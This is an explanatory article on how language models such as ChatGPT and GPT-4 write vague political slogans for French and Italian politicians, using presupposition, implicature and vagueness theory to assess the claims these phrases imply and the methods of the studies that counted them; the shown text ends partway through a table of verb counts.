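# Vague political slogans written by language models and the claims they imply

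## What are vague political slogans, and how can a sentence say more than it states?

A vague political slogan is a stock phrase, such as "build a better future" or "defend our values", that a speaker uses to recommend a goal without saying what would count as reaching it. Politicians have long used such phrases, and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce them too when a user asks for a political speech. Linguists are interested in these phrases because they can imply a disputed claim about a country, for instance that it has lost something or that someone threatens it, without stating it outright.

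For *Politicians vs ChatGPT* (2024), Garassino, Masia and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 in July 2023 to continue campaign speeches in the persona of four party leaders who agree on very little: Emmanuel Macron (the centrist French president), Marine Le Pen (of the nationalist Rassemblement National), Giorgia Meloni (of the right-wing Fratelli d'Italia) and Nicola Zingaretti (of the centre-left Partito Democratico). For Macron the model wrote, in French, that we must "build a better future for all". Le Pen's version was "a better future for France", Meloni's, in Italian, was for "all of us", and Zingaretti's was for "the next generation". The four versions differ little except in who benefits. A verb and object that recur across texts and speakers with hardly any change form a stock phrase.

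The Le Pen sentence goes on to describe a future in which the nation "regains its pride and influence". A nation can only regain what it has lost, so the wording implies, without stating it, that France has lost both. What the wording implies, whether readers pick up the claim, and whether it changes their opinions are separate questions, and evidence about one does not settle the others.

### Stating, presupposing and implying

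The most direct way to communicate a claim is to assert it, which means saying it and meaning it. Someone who says "Fred snores" and means it has asserted that Fred snores. Someone speaking ironically says something without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of a truck driver in a blizzard who reports that "the weather's lovely." In one of his campaign speeches, President Macron asserted that unemployment had fallen to its lowest level in fifteen years, a claim that listeners can check against unemployment figures.

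Assertions change the common ground, which is the linguists' term for the information that the parties to a conversation treat as shared. Stalnaker (2002) traces the term to lectures by the philosopher Paul Grice. Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message. Both men know, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes to them both in one email, her visit is common ground between them. In politics, speakers can mention common ground without arguing for it. When the Italian politician Dario Franceschini referred in 2020 to "the absence of international tourism", an audience living through the lockdowns did not need convincing.

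Franceschini's phrase presupposes that the tourists had stayed away, without asserting it. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, and negating the sentence normally leaves it in place. "John stopped smoking" presupposes that John used to smoke. *The Role of Implicitness in Persuasive Argumentation*, by Coppola, Cimmino and colleagues, gives a political example: "The Prime Minister has to stop making false promises" presupposes that the Prime Minister has been making them.

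The word or construction that signals a presupposition is its trigger. In both examples the trigger is "stop", a change-of-state verb, which describes a change and so presupposes an earlier state. Garassino and colleagues also count "build" and "defend" in this class, which matters for slogans. Another common trigger is the definite description, a noun phrase that presupposes that its referent exists. When Meloni promised in a real speech to demolish "the Euromonster", the phrase presupposed that there was one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many other triggers, including "know", "before" and proper names. A presupposition in a speech isn't evidence of a trick, because triggers are common in ordinary talk.

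Speakers often presuppose things their hearers did not know. Someone who hears that Theo will bring his wet suit, and who did not know he owned one, will usually accept without comment that he does. This is called accommodation, and the linguist Lauri Karttunen, who described it in 1974, thought it "the rule rather than the exception". It can also happen in politics. Alfonso Bonafede of Italy's Five Star Movement once spoke of "the lack of the citizens' freedom in Italy". A listener who does not question the phrase has accommodated the claim that Italians are not free. Garassino and colleagues discuss this example alongside Franceschini's remark about missing tourists. They call presuppositions like Bonafede's, whose content is disputable, tendentious or false, potentially manipulative presuppositions, and they add that which label fits always depends partly on context.

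Theories conflict on how easily a contentious claim gets past hearers when a sentence presupposes it. Garassino and colleagues cite experiments in which people processed presupposed content without attending to all its details, and infer that such content can escape a hearer's critical attention. The encyclopedia's article on presupposition, however, reports that accommodation is often observed to work only if the new information is "not contentious or otherwise remarkable". If that always held, hearers would balk at exactly the presuppositions that worry critics of political language. Only experiments with readers can show which happens, and how often. Letting a claim pass is also weaker than believing it. In Stalnaker's account of common ground, a person can accept a claim, in the sense of treating it as true for the purposes of the conversation, without believing it, although by default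 people believe what they accept.

A conversational implicature is something a hearer infers from what the speaker said and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. Suppose Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." Alan infers that she is not going, although she has not said so, because otherwise her answer would have nothing to do with his question. If he had asked what she was doing today, the same answer would have implied nothing about the party. Coppola and colleagues give a political example: "Our country cannot grow without keeping electoral promises". The sentence does not mention the government, but a hearer who wonders why the speaker brings up promises will conclude that the government has been breaking them.

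The difference between saying and implying affects how we judge speakers. If Barb really did have to work but knew she was going to the party anyway, she misled Alan without lying to him.

### The negation test and the cancellation test

Two tests distinguish these kinds of content. In the negation test, we negate the sentence and check which content remains. In the cancellation test, we check whether the same speaker can go on to deny or withdraw the content and still make sense.

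| Content | Kind | Negation test | Cancellation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| John does not smoke now | Assertion ("John stopped smoking") | Disappears: "John didn't stop smoking" | Fails: "John stopped smoking, but he still smokes" |
| John used to smoke | Presupposition (same sentence) | Survives: "John didn't stop smoking" | Fails: "John stopped smoking, but he never smoked" |
| Barb is not going to the party | Conversational implicature ("I have to work") | Disappears: "I don't have to work" | Works: "I have to work, but I might be able to leave early" |

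Both tests require judgment. A speaker can cancel a presupposition in a negative sentence, as in "John didn't stop smoking, because he never smoked." Linguists therefore also test the inference in other settings, such as a question ("Has John stopped smoking?") or an if-clause. Some inferences survive negation but not these other settings. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not.

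The terms also overlap in practice, which has caused some confusion. People often call what slogans convey their "implicatures", which is consistent with one established usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on implicature lists "stop" and "again" among the triggers of conventional implicature, which depends on the meaning of the words and not on the conversation. But the main studies of model-written political text count presuppositions, not conversational implicatures, and Garassino and colleagues name vagueness as a topic for later work.

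A study that counts only presuppositions covers just part of what a speech leaves unsaid, as figures for human speakers show. Coppola and colleagues report on 846 speeches by 138 Italian politicians, about 3.2 million tokens (words and punctuation marks), in which annotators tagged four kinds of implicit content. Per 100,000 tokens, they found 382 implicatures, 366 presuppositions, 209 cases of vagueness and 79 topicalisations, which present a point as if it were already under discussion. Presuppositions made up roughly a third of the total. Language models may mix the four in different proportions.

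### Vague, ambiguous, false, generic

"Mary has 11 siblings" is precise because counting settles whether it is true. "Mary has many siblings" is vague because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, its truth can remain unclear even after someone has counted. Almost every word is vague to some degree, so a useful definition has to consider context. Mannaioli's Italian study of vagueness as a persuasive strategy, *La vaghezza linguistica come strategia implicita persuasiva e fenomeno di interfaccia* (2023), gives the example of two pieces of furniture, one 120 cm high and the other 190 cm. "Let's take the tall one" then clearly means the 190 cm piece. The vagueness that matters in politics is the kind that context does not resolve. Mannaioli cites a 2019 rally speech in which Le Pen attacked "a certain" group of employers, greedy for ill-gotten profits, for their part in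 human trafficking, a grave accusation made without anything in the context to identify them.

Vagueness differs from ordinary ambiguity. "Bat" is ambiguous because it has two unrelated meanings, an animal and a piece of sports equipment. "Tall" is vague because its possible meanings differ only in degree, such as taller than 185 cm or taller than 186 cm. Some words are also vague because they leave open which qualities count and how much weight each should get. The encyclopedia gives "good" and "intelligent" as examples, and "better" in "a better future" is vague in the same way. The phrase can mean lower taxes to one voter and more hospitals to another.

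Bertrand Russell observed in 1923 that a vague belief is more likely to be true than a precise one, since more possible facts would verify it. Mannaioli applies this to politics, arguing that a vague speaker is hard to refute and may seem well informed at no risk. Mannaioli bases this argument on an analysis of examples and calls for experiments to test it.

Much vagueness is harmless or even helpful. Someone who says "I'll call you later, I have to finish some things" spares a friend the details, and a forecaster who is unsure ought to sound unsure. Mannaioli places such uses on a scale of cooperativeness. Deliberate withholding is at the least cooperative end, and some uncomfortable cases fall in between, such as a doctor telling a patient that they have "just a little bit" of a hernia. The patient may feel better, but may also need to know how serious the hernia is.

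A single phrase can combine vagueness with the other devices. When Luigi Di Maio was Italy's foreign minister, he said he expected "results, not only photo opportunities" from a G20 summit. This implicates that some people had used earlier meetings for publicity, but leaves open who they were and which meetings they had attended. Vagueness can also combine with presupposition. In the line that ChatGPT wrote for Le Pen, "regains" presupposes a loss, while "pride and influence" leaves open what France lost and when.

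The word "generic" also has several senses. Critics who call a slogan generic mean that its wording is stock and would suit almost any speaker. Mannaioli uses the word for expressions with an open-ended reference, such as "people", "problems" or "change". In linguistics, a generic is usually a sentence about a kind that can be true despite exceptions, such as "tigers have stripes", which remains true even if one tiger has none. "We will build a better future" is generic in the critics' sense but not in the linguistic sense.

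### Slogans before language models

Complaints about this sort of language are much older than the technology. In *Politics and the English Language* (1946), Orwell described political prose as "phrases tacked together like the sections of a prefabricated hen-house". One of the examples was a pamphlet about Germany that used the phrase "laying the foundations" of a unified Europe. Orwell gave two explanations. Ready-made phrases save effort, particularly for someone who is speaking in public or dictating in a hurry. They also help to hide things, because much political speech defends what its speakers could not defend openly, and so relies on euphemism and "sheer cloudy vagueness". Orwell wrote that a speaker who repeats familiar phrases on a platform has gone some distance "toward turning himself into a machine". The essay is a polemic based on hand-picked examples and contains no measurements.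 The distinction between the two explanations still matters, because only the second requires a speaker with something to hide.

American propaganda analysts had reached a similar conclusion a few years earlier. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which set out to teach the public how to recognise propaganda, listed seven common devices, including the "glittering generality" (reproduced in Sproule, 2001). Its bulletin, reprinted as Macmillan's *How to Detect Propaganda*, explained that the propagandist uses "virtue words" such as truth, freedom and honor to identify a programme with virtue. The Institute objected to how propagandists use these words, rather than to the words themselves, because they "mean different things to different people" (quoted on Propaganda Critic's web page *Glittering Generalities*). Orwell likewise noticed that defenders of every kind of regime claim the word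 "democracy" and resist any agreed definition for fear of having to give it up.

Campaigns still use such phrases, and rival parties still share them. Labor fought the 2025 Australian election on "Building Australia's future", while its main opponents, the Liberals, had campaigned in 2004 on "Protecting, securing, building Australia's future" (Monash Lens, *Australia's 2025 election has given us a pair of F-grade slogans*). The article charitably suggests that slogans are this forgettable because one line has to serve an increasingly diverse electorate. That may also be why Coppola and colleagues found more vagueness in Italian rally and meeting speeches (261 cases per 100,000 tokens) than in speeches to official assemblies (203).

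The Liberals' own slogan in 2025 was "Let's get Australia back on track". New Zealand's conservatives had used "Get our country back on track" two years before. Zingaretti, a centre-left politician, had also spoken in Italian of getting the country "back on track", in one of the human speeches that Garassino and colleagues compared with ChatGPT's.

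## What does a phrase like "build a better future" or "defend our borders" imply?

Stock phrases imply different kinds of things, and some imply hardly anything. Five phrases that ChatGPT wrote for French and Italian politicians show these differences. Two come from the study of ChatGPT 3.5 by Garassino and colleagues. The other three come from the sequel by Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025), *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts*, for which GPT-4 wrote new speeches in February 2024. The sequel keeps Macron, Le Pen and Meloni but replaces Zingaretti with Elly Schlein, a later leader of his party.

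The table applies the negation and cancellation tests to each phrase. Where the model's wording is only part of a sentence, the table uses a short sentence in place of the rest.

| Phrase | What the speaker states | What the wording implies | Negation test | Cancellation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is time to regain control of our destiny" | The moment to take control has come | We had control and lost it | Survives: "It isn't time to regain control" | Fails: "It is time to regain control, but we never lost it" |
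| "The rise of populism, nationalism and authoritarianism" | Nothing yet, as this is only a noun phrase | Populism has grown | Survives: "We don't have to fight the rise of populism" | Fails: "We must fight the rise of populism, but populism hasn't grown" |
| "A Europe that defends its borders" | We want such a Europe | Someone threatens the borders | Weakens: "We don't have to defend our borders" | Odd, but possible: "We must defend our borders, though nobody threatens them now" |
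| "We must build a Europe that listens" | We have a duty to build it | Today's Europe does not listen | Disappears: "We don't have to build a Europe that listens" | Works: "We must build a Europe that listens, as we have done for years" |
| "Build a better future" | We should work for a better future | At most, that the present falls short | Disappears: "We don't have to build a better future" | Works: "We must build a better future, though life is already good" |

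### From "regain" to "a better future"

ChatGPT wrote the line about regaining control of "our destiny" in Italian for Meloni, and gave Le Pen nearly the same one in French, about "our ability to take our destiny back into our own hands". "Regain" behaves like a presupposition trigger, because the loss it implies remains when the line becomes a question ("Is it time to regain control of our destiny?") or an if-clause ("If we regain control of our destiny, young people will stay"). A rival who answers "No, it isn't time" still implies the loss. To dispute it, the rival has to object to the verb, for example by saying "We can't regain what we never lost."

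Human politicians use the same device. Cominetti, Cimmino and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulative impact of implicit communication*, quote a speech from the 2019 European election campaign in which Le Pen described the peoples of Europe standing up "to take back the power that has been taken away from them". Her line implies more than ChatGPT's does, because if power "has been taken away", somebody took it. Cominetti and colleagues read the passage as an accusation against the European Union. ChatGPT's line doesn't imply that anyone took control of the country's destiny, since a country can lose that control through bad luck or its own mistakes.

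The left uses this device too. In 2006, when Silvio Berlusconi governed Italy, it campaigned with the slogan "Let's re-open the future", which implies that the future was closed. Lombardi Vallauri (2016) points out in *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies* that saying so outright would have sounded excessive even to sympathisers, and the campaign mainly targeted undecided voters.

"Defend" is a harder case because the verb has two uses. "The garrison defended the town" means that someone attacked it, but "the navy defends the coast" can be true through decades of peace. In the second sense, a politician can call for the defence of borders that nobody is threatening, as a matter of vigilance. The call still sounds odd, because a hearer who assumes that the speaker has a reason for raising the subject will infer a threat. This inference is a conversational implicature. Elsewhere,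 ChatGPT stated a threat openly when it had Le Pen complain that the European Union held France in a "stranglehold" and was "threatening our national identity".

The model wrote *une Europe qui défende ses frontières* in the French original, with the verb in the subjunctive, which the English translation does not show. French uses the subjunctive in such clauses for something the speaker wants but does not assume already exists. The line therefore suggests a second claim, that the present Europe fails to defend its borders.

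Similarly, "a Europe that listens" mainly implies that Europe doesn't listen now. When someone says "We need a mayor who listens", people usually infer that the current mayor doesn't, because they assume nobody would ask for what the town already has. But the speaker can withdraw the criticism without contradiction by adding "like the one we have", so it is an implicature.

Implicatures of this kind can also be ambiguous. Another slogan of the Italian left in 2006 was "A public health service that works means more freedom". Lombardi Vallauri takes it to imply that the right was about to cut the health service. A reader could just as well infer that the existing service didn't work, which would be a complaint about the right's record rather than a forecast about its plans.

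Garassino and colleagues found that GPT-4 used "build a Europe" for three of the four politicians and changed the description that followed. Its version of Macron wanted to build a "stronger, more welcoming, and more united" France and Europe, and its version of Schlein a fairer and more humane Italy and Europe. These comparatives imply milder criticism than its version of Le Pen's call for a Europe that listens. A Europe that could be fairer may already be quite fair, but calling for one that listens suggests that the current one does not listen at all.

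The verb also affects what a slogan implies. In another passage GPT-4's Schlein says that "we defend" an open, multicultural Europe, which suggests that Europe is already open and might stop being so. "Build" suggests that Europe still lacks what the speaker wants. Two speakers who want the same kind of Europe can therefore imply opposite things about the existing one.

"Build a better future" has much less to dispute. "Better" could mean better than the present, than the future under another government, or than whatever would happen if nobody did anything, and hardly anyone opposes any of these. ChatGPT's additions do little to make the phrase more specific. Writing as Zingaretti, it promised "a future based on solidarity, equality and justice", which adds three more words that each party can define for itself. Writing as Meloni, it spoke for people who are "not satisfied with empty words"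 and who "take concrete action to build a better future for all of us", but the sentence includes no specific action.

A voter who thinks the government is ruining the country may hear "a better future" as an attack on the government, but most of that claim comes from what the voter already believes. The same words in a speech by the head of that government would sound like a promise to carry on.

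### Nouns made from verbs

A speaker who says "populism is growing" asserts a claim that a listener can dispute. Nominalisation turns the same event into a noun phrase, "the rise of populism", and the speaker can then say something else about it, for instance that it is worrying. The definite article presupposes that there is such a rise, and the noun "rise", like the verb it comes from, presupposes that populists were weaker before.

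Garassino and colleagues explain why this works using a 2022 paper by Cominetti and Giunta, which places nouns and verbs on a scale. Nouns for things, such as "table", are at one end. Verbs are at the other end and come with participants, as when somebody continues something or submits to somebody. Event nouns such as "continuation" and "failure" are in between. They describe events, as verbs do, but the speaker can grammatically leave out the participants.

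GPT-4, speaking as Le Pen, for example, referred to "the continuation of an immigration policy that is out of control". The phrase implies that somebody is continuing the policy but doesn't identify them. "President Macron is continuing an immigration policy that is out of control" names a person, who can answer that the policy has changed or is under control. In the noun phrase, the claims that the policy is continuing and that it is out of control are treated as background, and nobody in particular has reason to answer them.

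"The rise of populism" omits less, because a rise involves only one thing, and the phrase names it. But populism is an abstraction, and the phrase doesn't identify the parties or politicians the speaker has in mind. The real Macron was more direct in one speech in the corpus, referring to an "international" of populists and xenophobes, meaning people working together across borders.

A speaker can use an event noun and still say who was involved. In a real speech, Le Pen attacked "the submission" of the European People's Party, the main centre-right group in the European Parliament, to Germany's Christian Democrats. She said who submitted to whom, but the phrase still presupposes that the submission took place. In other real speeches, Meloni ("that failure") and Schlein ("the swindle") used shorter phrases that leave out who was involved.

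Garassino and colleagues expected event nouns to be especially common among disputable presuppositions, but did not find this. Event nouns made up 27% of the definite descriptions they had marked as potentially manipulative, both in the politicians' speeches (21 of 77) and in GPT-4's (9 of 33). Nine examples are too few to settle the matter, and the paper does not report how common event nouns are among undisputed definite descriptions, so we can't tell whether 27% is high or low. The grammatical argument that nominalisation can hide a claim still holds, but these figures don't show that speakers favour it for that purpose.

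### Vagueness as a way of leaving things unsaid

Presupposition explains what is disputable in "regain control of our destiny", but not why it is so hard to say exactly what the phrase means, or why "a better future" appeals to people when it presupposes so little. We need an account of vagueness to explain those. Garassino and colleagues coded their GPT-4 corpus for vagueness but left the results out of the paper, so the account has to come from studies of human politicians and advertisers.

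The most developed account is Mannaioli's, which treats vagueness as related to implicature because both leave the hearer to supply part of the message. *Vagueness as an implicit-encoding persuasive strategy* (Mannaioli, Ansani and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "marked vagueness" for expressions that leave part of their content implicit and that the hearer cannot pin down to one meaning, so nobody can fully verify or falsify them.

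This definition depends mainly on the condition that the hearer cannot recover the precise meaning. If a candidate has just promised a new railway line and higher pensions, and ends with "That is how we will build a better future", the audience knows roughly what the phrase refers to. The same words are vague in the marked sense if the speech proposed no measures. Classifying a slogan therefore requires reading the text around it and considering what the audience already knows about the speaker.

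Mannaioli (2023), in *La vaghezza linguistica come strategia implicita persuasiva*, distinguishes several types of vagueness. Lexical vagueness comes from the words themselves: quantifiers such as "some", approximations such as "more or less", and broad nouns such as "problems" or "change". One of Mannaioli's examples is the slogan of the Indian technology company Infosys, "Powered by intellect, driven by values". One customer may take "values" to mean concern for the environment and another may take it to mean durable products, so the company would risk losing one of them if it named its values. When ChatGPT's Meloni promises to "defend our values", each listener can likewise decide which values are meant.

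Syntactic vagueness comes from a missing part of the sentence. The Italian beer brand Peroni used a slogan that means "More taste, with less", without specifying less of what. The beer had less alcohol and fewer calories, but readers might also have thought of the price or the packaging. "Better", "safer" and "stronger" are vague in the same way in political slogans, because the speaker leaves out the other half of the comparison. Tsvetkova (2024), in *Usage of Expressions in Slogans From Political Campaigns*, calls this "the unfinished claim", a term from Jeffrey Schrank's 1974 analysis of advertising. "The continuation of an immigration policy" is another example, because it leaves out who continues the policy.

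Vagueness by metaphor arises when an image has no single literal meaning. At a rally in 2014, Luigi Di Maio imagined an Italy brave enough to go to the Germans and the Chinese and tell them that Italians come first. Mannaioli notes that this could refer to trade, energy supplies or contracts, and that Italy's dealings with Germany, a fellow member of the European Union, follow quite different rules from its dealings with China. Similarly, "a Europe that listens" might mean more referendums, more power for national parliaments, or just more opinion polls. "Build" in "build a better future" is also a metaphor, and it doesn't specify how that future would be achieved.

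Mannaioli groups metaphor with irony and hyperbole as "vagueness by implicature". In all three, the hearer can tell that the speaker isn't being literal, but not exactly what the speaker means. Mannaioli and colleagues give an example of hyperbole from the 2019 European elections. Meloni's poster, in Italian, and that of Yannick Jadot, a French Green, in French, both promised to "change everything" in Europe. The two candidates presumably wanted very different changes. A voter who knew their parties could guess some of them, but neither poster committed its candidate to any. In *Vagueness in political speeches*, Mannaioli (2025) counts three types: lexical vagueness, syntactic vagueness and vagueness by metaphor.

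According to Mannaioli, speakers choose such wording because it combines a weak denotation with a clear connotation. The expressions refer to very little in particular, but everyone can tell whether they are meant as praise or blame. "A better future" is obviously good and "a certain group of employers" is obviously bad, whatever either refers to. Greater precision would please some listeners and put off others. This plausibly explains what speakers gain, and the Meloni and Jadot posters fit it well. But Mannaioli and colleagues' own experiment measured how long people take to read vague sentences, not what they come to believe.

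### When a claim is both vague and taken for granted

According to Lombardi Vallauri, vague expressions and implicatures hide content, since the hearer has to work out part of the message. Presuppositions put the content into words but hide the speaker's responsibility for introducing it, as if everyone already knew it. A single phrase can be vague and also carry a presupposition, so it can hide both content and responsibility.

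Lombardi Vallauri's examples include Italian advertisements for diet food from the 1980s. One announced that "the freshness of Jocca", a brand of cheese, had only 7% fat. The advertiser asserts the fat content, which anyone can check on the packet, but uses a definite description to take the freshness for granted. "Freshness" is also so vague that it would be difficult to prove the cheese lacked it. Lombardi Vallauri argues that the company cared more about the freshness than the fat, because all the competing diet products were low in fat and shoppers wanted one that tasted good.

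"Regain control of our destiny" has the same structure. If ChatGPT had written "regain control of our interest rates" instead, the phrase would also presuppose a loss, but one that people could date and check, since Italy gave up its own monetary policy when it adopted the euro in 1999. They could then argue about whether that was a good trade. No one can look up when Italy lost control of its "destiny". A listener who wants to object must first point out that the slogan presupposes a loss, and then guess what the speaker thinks Italy has lost. If the listener guesses interest rates, the speaker can reply that the point was really about immigration.

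Tsvetkova cites a similar observation about advertising, that advertisers can deny having meant what their audience inferred. A politician facing an awkward question can do the same. Speakers can't deny a presupposition this way, but vagueness partly makes up for this, because they can keep claiming that something was lost while changing what that something is.

Speaking through a broadcast or poster may also help the speaker, because the audience can't interrupt the way a hearer in conversation can to ask, "Wait a minute, when did we lose it?" Lombardi Vallauri suggests that each person may then take everyone else's silence for agreement. He supports this hypothesis with examples of advertisements and slogans, not observations of people reading them.

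Mannaioli makes a similar claim about vague implicatures, which have two layers of protection. Mannaioli gives the example of an advertisement that asked what the world would be like without Nutella, and says it is practically impossible to react critically to such a message. This seems too strong. People do mock empty slogans, and a listener can reject "regain control of our destiny" as meaningless without working out what it means. Vagueness also has a drawback for the speaker. A slogan that implies a loss without saying what was lost, when, or who was to blame can't be refuted, but it also gives the listener little to be angry about.

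### Are "build" and "defend" really triggers?

There is a serious objection to classifying "defend" as a change-of-state verb. Garassino and colleagues give "stop" and "continue" as typical examples, and "defend" does not behave like either. Someone who successfully defends a border leaves it where it was, and the verb implies nothing definite about an earlier state.

"Build" describes a change, but the implication about the earlier state disappears under negation. "They built a bridge" implies that this bridge did not exist before, but "They didn't build a bridge" does not imply that there was none, since they may have found one already standing. In the GPT-4 study, Garassino and colleagues introduce change-of-state verbs with a real line of Macron's about starting to build "a European Power". The presupposition that the work had not yet begun comes from "start", a standard trigger, and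 would remain if almost any other verb replaced "build".

To examine change-of-state verbs more closely, Garassino and colleagues selected six common ones: "defend", "protect", "build", "reinforce", "put in place" and "promote". "Build" and "defend" account for 26 of the 51 uses they counted in GPT-4's speeches, so the count would fall by about half if these two are not triggers.

The second part of the objection is that analysts may read claims into the text. In both studies, two annotators separately listed the potentially manipulative presuppositions, compared their lists, discussed the differences and discarded any case that remained in doubt. They measured their agreement only afterwards, when they labelled the type of trigger in the cases they had accepted. In the GPT-4 study, agreement on that label was high, with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, between 0.82 and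 0.97. But this shows only that the two applied the categories consistently. Two annotators can agree that "build" is a change-of-state verb and both be wrong that the sentence presupposes anything disputable.

An analyst's reading of a slogan can go far beyond its words. One of Tsvetkova's examples is a billboard from the 2023 local elections in Bulgaria that read "For a free Simitli", after the town where the candidate was standing. Tsvetkova takes the message to be that a vote for the candidate would help to end corruption and support a democratic administration. Local voters may well have understood it that way, but the slogan doesn't mention corruption. "Free" is also a pun on the name of the candidate's party, the Union of Free Democrats, and a passer-by might have noticed only that. Tsvetkova did not ask voters how they understood the slogan, and proposes that later research should.

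Defenders of the corpus studies can reply that a phrase counts if it conveys a disputable claim, even if its verb is not on a standard list. Lombardi Vallauri discusses a Catholic poster with a line from the Pope, "Don't let them steal your hope". "Steal" is not a change-of-state trigger like "stop", but the warning makes little sense unless somebody is trying to steal your hope. Philosophers of language call this a felicity condition, something that must hold for a speech act such as a warning to be appropriate. Lombardi Vallauri leaves open whether the poster conveys the claim this way, by implicature, or both. "We must defend our borders" can work the same way, since a call to defend something is hard to understand unless it is in some danger. The annotators' habit of dropping doubtful cases also counts in their favour, although it cannot correct a mistake they shared.

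This is a good defence of the view that "defend our borders" implies a threat, but a weaker defence of the count. If the threat is an implicature, it belongs in a different category from the loss that "regain" presupposes, and findings about how people process presuppositions may not apply to it. The same is true of the criticism in "a Europe that listens", which comes from the description of Europe and would remain if the speaker said "we need" instead of "we must build".

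The reply does not work at all for "build a better future". Garassino and colleagues treat the phrase as emblematic of ChatGPT's potentially manipulative presuppositions, but do not say what it presupposes. It does not seem to imply anything that most listeners would dispute, whether as a presupposition, a felicity condition or an implicature. The phrase is vague and stock, but counting it alongside "regain control of our destiny" will make a speech full of platitudes seem to contain many hidden claims.

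## How do speeches written by language models differ from politicians' own?

When ChatGPT wrote speeches for French and Italian politicians, it used more disputable presuppositions than the politicians did but aimed fewer of them at opponents. The politicians often attacked their rivals, while ChatGPT mostly called for building, defending or protecting things. Garassino and colleagues found this with ChatGPT 3.5 and again with GPT-4, but each study compared only sixteen short texts. Larger studies of American speeches and tweets did not count presuppositions, but they found that models write more uniformly than politicians and usually more cheerfully.

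### Eight real speeches and eight generated ones

Both studies used two real speeches by each of four politicians and a ChatGPT-written counterpart to each speech. The real speeches came mainly from election rallies and were mostly about the European Union and immigration.

For the ChatGPT 3.5 study, Garassino and colleagues gave the model the politician's name, the party, the place, the election and a few lines of a real speech, then asked it to continue the speech. They wrote the prompts in English but asked for about 5,500 characters of French or Italian. For Zingaretti, they also told the model to be "persuasive and specific" and to emphasise "the importance of a cultural and democratic battle" for Italy's well-being.

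These instructions make the results harder to interpret. A model told to be persuasive may choose more loaded wording than it otherwise would, and a "cultural and democratic battle" is hard to describe specifically. The GPT-4 prompt omitted these instructions and gave the persona, the opening lines, the topic and a length of about 4,000 characters. The same main differences appeared, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation. Neither prompt supplied a policy programme, though, which a politician's staff would normally give a speechwriter.

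The ChatGPT 3.5 prompt also specified a "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses words, and a penalty meant to reduce repetition. Typing these numbers into a chat window doesn't normally change the model's settings. The researchers noticed that the output varied when they changed the numbers, but output varies from one run to the next anyway. They also ran the prompt through OpenAI's programming interface, where users can change the temperature, and found almost identical results for presuppositions.

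A more serious problem is that the texts differ in length. The real speeches in the ChatGPT 3.5 study are excerpts of about 1,000 words, while the generated ones have between 559 and 765. In the GPT-4 study, the real excerpts total 43,097 characters and the generated texts 29,553. Calculating rates corrects for length, but not for which parts of a speech the text includes. A model that writes a whole speech in 600 words is likely to include a rousing finish, where phrases like "together, we can build a better future" tend to appear, while an excerpt from a much longer speech may leave the finish out.

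Both studies also appear to use the same real speeches by Macron, Le Pen and Meloni, since the lengths match almost to the character and many of the quoted examples recur. Only Schlein's two speeches are new in the GPT-4 study. That study therefore tests whether a newer model behaves like the older one, but adds little evidence about how politicians speak.

In both studies, the two annotators agreed on a list of potentially manipulative presuppositions (PMPs), then labelled each one's trigger and its "discourse function", meaning what the speaker used it for. The options were criticism of rivals, self-praise, praise of others and stance-taking.

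The annotators' own views could matter most in drawing up the list, because people can disagree about whether a presupposition is disputable. Garassino and colleagues explain that they couldn't calculate the usual agreement statistics for this step because they had marked only the PMPs in the text. They could still have reported how many items appeared on both annotators' lists. Neither paper mentions hiding from the annotators which speeches ChatGPT had written.

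### More presuppositions, fewer definite descriptions

The annotators of the ChatGPT 3.5 study found 388 PMPs in total. ChatGPT used roughly twice as many per word as the politicians, and its rate was higher for all four speakers. The texts generated for Macron, Meloni and Zingaretti contained more PMPs than the politicians' own speeches, despite being more than a third shorter.

The difference between ChatGPT's rate of PMPs and the politicians' is much larger than Garassino and colleagues suggest when they call the effect small. They base that conclusion on a chi-square of 10.28 with three degrees of freedom and a Cramér's V of .16, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. Three degrees of freedom means that the test compared how ChatGPT's PMPs and the politicians' were spread over the four speakers, not how often each used them. If ChatGPT had used exactly three times as many PMPs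 as each politician, the two spreads would have been identical and V would have been zero.

Such tests also deserve less trust than usual because they treat each PMP as a separate observation. A model that repeats "build our future" three times in a speech has arguably made only one choice.

GPT-4 also used PMPs at a higher rate than the politicians, although the researchers did not test the difference for significance. The annotators found only 278 PMPs this time, in about the same amount of text. GPT-4 may have used fewer than ChatGPT 3.5, or the annotators, one of whom was new, may have applied a stricter standard. In the published abstract, Garassino and colleagues mention differences in "distribution and function" but not frequency, which they had mentioned in the preprint's abstract.

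The studies' results are more consistent for the kind of trigger. ChatGPT mostly used change-of-state verbs for its PMPs, while the politicians preferred definite descriptions. The difference was moderate in the ChatGPT 3.5 study (phi = .25, on the same scale as V). The politicians also used a wider range of other triggers. In the GPT-4 study, the two main kinds made up over 80% of the model's PMPs but only about 65% of the politicians'.

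In that study, the politicians used 1.8 disputable definite descriptions per thousand characters, and the model used 1.1. Many of the politicians' phrases are insults. Schlein spoke of "your inhuman decree" and "the wrong allies", and Le Pen of "l'UE.RSS", which merges the French abbreviations for the European Union and the Soviet Union. Such phrases let the speaker take the insult for granted and use the rest of the sentence to say something else.

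### Counting "build", "defend" and four other verbs

Garassino and colleagues searched the GPT-4 study's speeches for the six verbs they had selected and counted the uses that conveyed a PMP. In the table, the number before each slash is for GPT-4's version of the speaker and the number after it is for the real politician.

| Verb | Le Pen | Macron | Meloni | Schlein | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
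| Defend | 2 / 1 | 5 / 6 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 12 / 10 |
| Protect | 4 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Build | 3 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 5 / 0 | 14 / 6 |
| Reinforce | 2 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 |
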